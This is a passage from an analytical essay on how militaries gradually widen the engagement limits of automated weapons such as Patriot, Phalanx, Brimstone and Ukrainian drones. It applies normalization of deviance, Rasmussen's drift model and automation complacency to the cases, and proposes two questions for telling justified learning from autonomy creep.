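It is plausible that officials answer for delay but not for error, but this is harder to show because nobody writes down such a motive. If a rocket kills soldiers while a request waits for a signature, their commander has to explain the wait, whereas nobody may ever learn that a drone without a radio link hit the wrong truck. US investigators disciplined no one for the Tornado. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that international law governs human decisions and does not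 cover attacks in which software chooses the target. If that is right, holding anyone responsible for an error will become even harder.

But officials have sometimes had more to lose from errors than from delay. British forces in Afghanistan believed that insurgents gained from every mistake, and RAF crews guided each Brimstone missile by laser. The US Air Force restricted Patriot after Lieutenant White's death, even though the restriction could have let a missile through. In both wars, mistakes were hard to hide. The pressure to widen engagement envelopes is therefore probably strongest where nobody sees the errors.

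### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers had warned about the cold. The shuttle broke up and all seven people aboard died. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), Vaughan calls the process that led to the launch the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage, worked out a cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty, and the next shuttle came back safely. NASA then accepted a certain amount of erosion. The next review compared new damage with what the previous one had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone noticing how far. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that managers "continually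 expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". They followed every prescribed procedure, according to *Astronomy*, and they weren't reckless.

Patriot's history between the two Iraq wars closely resembles the NASA case. Exercises kept producing the same warnings, and the Army kept the system in service without fixing the causes. Bode and Watts add that the Army treated misclassified tracks as a software problem and repeatedly promised a technical fix, much as NASA relied on the putty in its shuttle booster joints.

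Other cases fit Vaughan's process poorly, because it requires a warning sign that people explain away. When the Army moved the Phalanx to land, engineers saw the danger from falling shells and changed the ammunition. The trial near Chasiv Yar widened the envelope in a single step. Russia moved quickly to daily attacks with the Molniya, and nothing suggests that its commanders regarded civilian deaths as a deviation they needed to explain.

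Ukraine's guided drones do not fit the theory neatly. Some systems now take over from the pilot much farther from the target than the early ones did, and each increase in distance may have seemed uneventful. But NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after a flight, while a crew whose drone has lost its link may see no damage and so have no warning sign to explain away.

The US directive requires officials to compare a modified weapon with the version they approved. This rule would help keep the standard from slipping, but some weapons, including Phalanx and Patriot, are exempt.

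### Cost, workload and the edge of safety

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen looks for the causes of accidents in ordinary work. He describes a workplace as a space with three edges: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from the first edge and staff push it away from the second, so it drifts towards the third. Where a system has several safeguards, people can break one without any visible effect, and each person relies on a safety margin that others may already have used up.

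His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments had decided on the ship's design, passenger numbers, sailing times and crew working patterns, and nobody saw how the decisions would combine.

The Tornado shootdown fits this model best because several safeguards had already failed, in the battery and in the jet, and each failure might have been harmless by itself. At Dhahran, crews did what was easiest and left the computer on. In Ukraine, operators learn to use guided drones much faster than piloted ones, so guided drones will tend to spread.

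Rasmussen also warns that people rarely follow work rules to the letter, so investigators can nearly always find someone who broke one. Japan's finding against two of Yugiri's officers may be an example, given the doubt about the length of the tow cable.

The model works less well where the pressure comes from an enemy. A shipping company can make a ferry safer by sailing later with fewer passengers, but an army that does less with a defensive gun may lose the people the gun protects, so staying within the limit can also be dangerous. The Army took the Phalanx to Iraq to save lives, and cost and workload had little to do with the decision.

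His remedy of making the edge visible and letting people practise close to it still applies. He doubts that wider safety margins last, because people adapt to them, and thinks that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps them up. The Patriot standby order shows what can happen when an order adds a margin that crews haven't practised with.

For an autonomous weapon, a written time limit could be a clear boundary. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes* quotes a Ukrainian developer who describes drones that can land, wait for an aircraft or a convoy, and then attack by themselves. If nobody has written down how long such a drone may wait, a crew that leaves one beside a road overnight breaks no limit.

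### Reliable machines and inattentive crews

People watch a machine less closely when it is nearly always right, which researchers call automation complacency. This complacency, combined with a wider envelope, can make a good weapon dangerous. The table uses invented figures for a system that proposes 1,000 targets, each of which an operator has to approve.

| Situation | False targets per 1,000 | Share the operator misses | Wrong attacks |
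|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software, alert operator | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Better software, complacent operator | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| The same pair in new conditions | 10 | 80% | 8 |

In the second row, the better software still reduces wrong attacks, but by a factor of two and a half instead of ten, because the operator has become complacent. In the third row, the army moves the weapon, and the software makes as many mistakes as the old version did. The operator has lost the habit of catching them, so there are four times as many wrong attacks as at the start. A test of the software alone would miss most of this increase, because it would show an error rate no worse than one the army had accepted before.

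Complacency explains much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003. Bode and Watts point out that supervision can leave operators with too little to do as well as too much, and the Army's laboratory partly blamed the crews' lack of vigilance on too little work. Complacency cannot explain attacks by drones that nobody was watching, or why commanders change written limits. It can shrink the human role while the written limits stay the same, so it is the only kind of widening that needs no approval.

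Crews can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Bode and Watts note that the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner's change in altitude, but the operators disregarded them.

### Whether air defence lowered the standard

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and examined four sets of shootdowns in detail: the airliners of 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the Patriot cases of 2003. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and as designers automated more tasks, operators moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice created an unspoken norm under which a much smaller human role counts as appropriate. Diplomats are now negotiating over "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, and may find that this practice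 has already made the phrase meaningless.

One of their examples is a 1987 US law that lets missile defences use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision", a phrase nobody has defined. According to Hawley, a "warm body" at the control station is nearly enough to meet this requirement. The 2023 directive also supports their argument. It exempts supervised defences against equipment from senior review, so the acceptance is now explicit, at least in the United States.

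The weakest part of the argument is the step from air defence to other weapons. The Navy gave operators more control over the Phalanx when it added boats to its targets. The British defence ministry accepted automatic C-RAM guns in Afghanistan while RAF crews in the same war were guiding every Brimstone by laser. These forces held two standards of human control at once, and the looser one did not spread to other weapons. Ukraine might be different, because the same companies and operators work on both interceptors and attack drones.

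The choice of cases also limits the comparison. All four are sets of shootdowns, so they are good evidence of how human control fails but not of how often it works, as it did when some Patriot crews held their fire in 2003. More trust in the machine might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

Some military researchers reject the standard of meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues object that it assumes a person who micro-manages the machine, whereas commanders routinely set a goal and limits and leave the rest to others. They note that the UN group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bode and Watts anticipated part of this objection. They accept that armies also control a weapon through its settings and where they use it, but argue that such limits failed in air defence and that control at the moment of use is decisive. The Tornado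 is a strong example for them, because Patriot's assigned role excluded aircraft and it shot one down anyway.

Even if a practice has become the norm, it is not acceptable just because armies are used to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* treats the kinds and levels of control that people ought to keep as a normative question. The history of air defence can inform the answer but cannot settle it.

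### When widening is justified

Some widening is arguably learning. Nobody can know in advance everything a weapon will be good for, and an army that never moved a limit would waste what it found out. The Phalanx can now stop boats and rockets because the Navy and the Army tried it against them. Refusing to widen the limits also harms people, such as soldiers under mortar fire at a base with no defence against it.

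A human decision does not guarantee fewer wrong targets either. People chose to fire on the Tornado and the A-6, and the F-16 pilot chose to fire on a Patriot battery. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes gives worse results, as with ship defences that must react faster than people can, or with hundreds of drones that share information and change course together. It calls human control an illusion that distracts from other solutions.

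The argument for leaving people out because they make mistakes is convincing for missiles over open water. It is weaker on land, where a person can learn things that a camera cannot, such as when a bus is due. It is also an empirical claim that the autonomous trials in Ukraine did not test, because nobody has published a comparison of the weapons' wrong hits with those of pilots. Until someone makes that comparison, human error justifies testing software against people but not leaving them out.

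### Telling learning from creep

Two questions distinguish justified learning from autonomy creep fairly well: did anyone gather evidence in the new conditions before the limit moved, and could someone have refused the change?

| Case | Evidence gathered first | Who could have refused | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran | Israeli data, not acted on in time | Nobody was asked | Creep |
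| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes, and much of it was bad | Army leaders | Creep |
| Phalanx Block 1B | Yes, but no published rate of mistaken boats | The Navy, then the operator | Learning |
| Phalanx on land | Some, in a hurry | The Army, when it validated the request | Learning, narrowly |
| Brimstone at Sebha | Surveillance of the site, smaller salvoes in trials | The commanders who approved the attack | Learning |
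| Brimstone in Ukraine | None public | Both governments | Unclear |
| Ukrainian guided drones | On following a vehicle, not on later updates | The ministry, for bulk purchases | Part learning, part creep |
| Near Chasiv Yar | None on record | Unknown | Unclear |
| Crimea | Unknown | The ministry, under its own ban | Unclear |
| Autonomous Molniya | None on record | Unknown | Not learning |

Patriot's automatic mode shows why the first question needs care. The Army had plenty of evidence from its own exercises and from Hawley, but evidence counts only if the people deciding look at it and a bad result can stop them. The Army's leaders could have refused, though no one asked them the whole question.

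The verdict on the guided drones is mixed because the ministry's test came only after units were already using dozens of AI-powered systems. One company failed, so passing was not automatic, but no published rule requires a company to repeat the test after it retrains its software.

An army can use a trial to gather evidence, and the flight at Chasiv Yar may have been such a trial. But without video from the drones, the operators learned little about what the software had missed or mistaken for a target. If the limit stayed where it was after that single flight, the trial was not creep, though it was a poor way to learn. If Ukrainian units later used it to justify the tests in Crimea, it would deserve a harsher judgment.

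The Molniya fails on the evidence but is not really a case of creep, because removing the antenna was a large, obvious step that someone in Russia presumably decided on. The two questions can show that a widening was not learning, but it counts as creep only if small steps also hid the decision.

The second question is easy to answer too generously, because someone can nearly always refuse on paper. To refuse in practice, that person needs enough time and information to judge the request, must review it before the switch is made, and must be able to say no without being blamed for the next casualty. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, armies usually operate loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, with human approval, although some of these weapons appear able to attack without it. For those weapons, someone must be able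 to stop a unit from skipping the approval.

Where militaries kept limits narrow, they often prohibited wider use unless someone approved it. RAF crews over Afghanistan did not have to argue against the radar search, because it needed approval first. The same was true of the guns on the Korean border and the converted Tomahawks. The limit on Patriot is weaker, because a commander would probably lift it during an attack, when there is no time to gather evidence and hardly anyone would want to refuse.
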